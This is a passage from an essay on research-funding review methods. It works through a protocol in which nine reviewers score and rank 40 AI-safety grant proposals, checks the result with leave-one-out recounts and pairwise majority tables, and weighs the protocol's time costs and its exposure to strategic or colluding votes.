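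Agreement between surveys protects only against causes of error that differ between them. If all the surveys took place soon after a new AI scandal, it would push their results the same way. Surveys can also agree more easily on a comparison of two answers than on the order of a long list. The most severe risks in the Delphi study were almost level, so a second wording would probably reorder them even if the experts' opinions stayed the same. A panel that asks in several ways may find agreement on which risks belong near the top but not on their exact order, and it can publish groups of risks instead of a numbered list.

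### Forty proposals and nine reviewers

Suppose a safety funder has 40 proposals, nine reviewers and money for ten grants of equal size. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Before the call:** The funder runs a wiki survey among researchers to find missing topics. It publishes the rules for every later step.
2. **Practice:** Each reviewer scores three proposals from an earlier round, so that nobody learns the standard on a live application.
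3. **Scores:** Reviewers read the 40 proposals in separate, balanced orders. They privately score from 1 to 6 how much good each grant would do. They can change any score until they have finished, and then the scores are final.
4. **Rankings:** Without seeing anyone else's scores, each reviewer ranks their best 20 proposals. The top one gets 20 points, the next 19, and so on.
5. **Recounts:** Staff make one top ten from the average scores and another from the ranking points. They then repeat both counts nine times, leaving out a different reviewer each time. This produces 20 top tens.
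6. **Sorting:** The funder supports proposals that appear in all 20 and declines those that appear in none. The rest go to a meeting.
7. **Meeting:** The panel discusses only the contested proposals. Each reviewer then privately ranks them, and staff publish the table of majorities between every pair.

In a typical case, six proposals might appear in all 20 lists, 25 in none and nine in some. The nine would compete for the remaining four grants. Discussing each of them for 12 minutes would take just under two hours. The nine make 36 pairs, which fit on one page, while all 40 proposals would make 780.

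If four of the nine proposals each beat all of the other five in the table, the funder supports those four. If a cycle of majorities spans the funding cutoff, the funder supports every proposal above the cycle and draws lots for the remaining grants among those in it. For example, two proposals might each beat the other seven, followed by four that form a cycle and all beat the last three. The funder then supports the first two and picks two of the four by lot. The result does not depend on any voting order or point scheme.

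A proposal that comes 4th on average scores but 18th on ranking points is worth discussing at the meeting, and the recounts can help explain the gap. If the gap closes when one reviewer is left out, that reviewer's scores were probably extreme. Gallo and colleagues give an example in which 14 of 16 judges rank one proposal first, but very poor scores from the other two give another proposal a better average. If the gap remains in every recount, the panel may be divided, or reviewers may be ranking a similar proposal above it. Staff can check for the second possibility by merging overlapping proposals and counting again, and reviewers can then discuss whether the funder needs both.

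Scores and rankings measure different things, so neither overrules the other. Scores show whether a proposal is good enough to fund. If the panel scores all 40 proposals poorly, the funder should keep some of its money, even though rankings would still produce a top ten. Rankings show which proposals reviewers would give up last, which matters more when good proposals outnumber grants.

Recounting with one reviewer left out at a time needs only a spreadsheet, but it understates the uncertainty because any two recounts share at least seven reviewers. A funder with a statistician could use the Swiss model's intervals instead.

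### Objections

This protocol isn't neutral either. The organiser chooses to use 20 ranked places, two formats and equal weight for every reviewer, and could try many checks and publish only those that support a preferred result. Announcing the checks before anyone scores a proposal prevents this, but it doesn't prevent errors common to all 20 lists, since the same reviewers produced them from the same applications. For example, a panel with no specialist in model security may undervalue that field in every recount.

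The checks also take scarce expert time. At half an hour per proposal, reading all 40 takes each reviewer 20 hours. Practice adds about an hour, the ranking 45 minutes and the final ranking 15 minutes, for a total of about two hours, or 10%. Most panels would meet anyway, and this meeting covers nine proposals instead of 40.

The funder can save more time by giving each proposal four or five readers at first, or 20 proposals per reviewer. A study that Wang cites found that average scores predicted a funding board's decisions much better than single scores did, and that using more than four reviewers brought no material gain. If 16 proposals were still contested, each reviewer would have about eight left to read, for a total of 14 hours instead of 20. Because reviewers would no longer all score the same proposals, the funder would have to correct for differences in strictness, as the Swiss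 model does. Agreement with a board's decisions is also weak evidence that scores predict which research later succeeds.

Published rules make it easier to plan a dishonest ballot, and Gibbard's theorem rules out a voting system that removes the temptation. A reviewer could, for example, leave a strong rival of their favourite out of their top 20. Acting alone, they can't get that rival declined at the sorting stage if it reaches the top ten without their ballot, because one of the recounts leaves that ballot out. For the same reason, one supporter alone can't secure a grant without a meeting. In the final table, a dishonest ranking changes one vote in each pairwise comparison, which affects the result only when the majority is five to four.

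Two reviewers who trade support can influence the result more than one acting alone, and Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that rankings don't prevent such deals. Keeping the rules secret would make deals harder, but it would also let the organiser change the rules after seeing the ballots. It is safer to publish the rules and hide the running results until every ballot is final, so that reviewers know how the organiser will count their votes but not which votes are worth trading.
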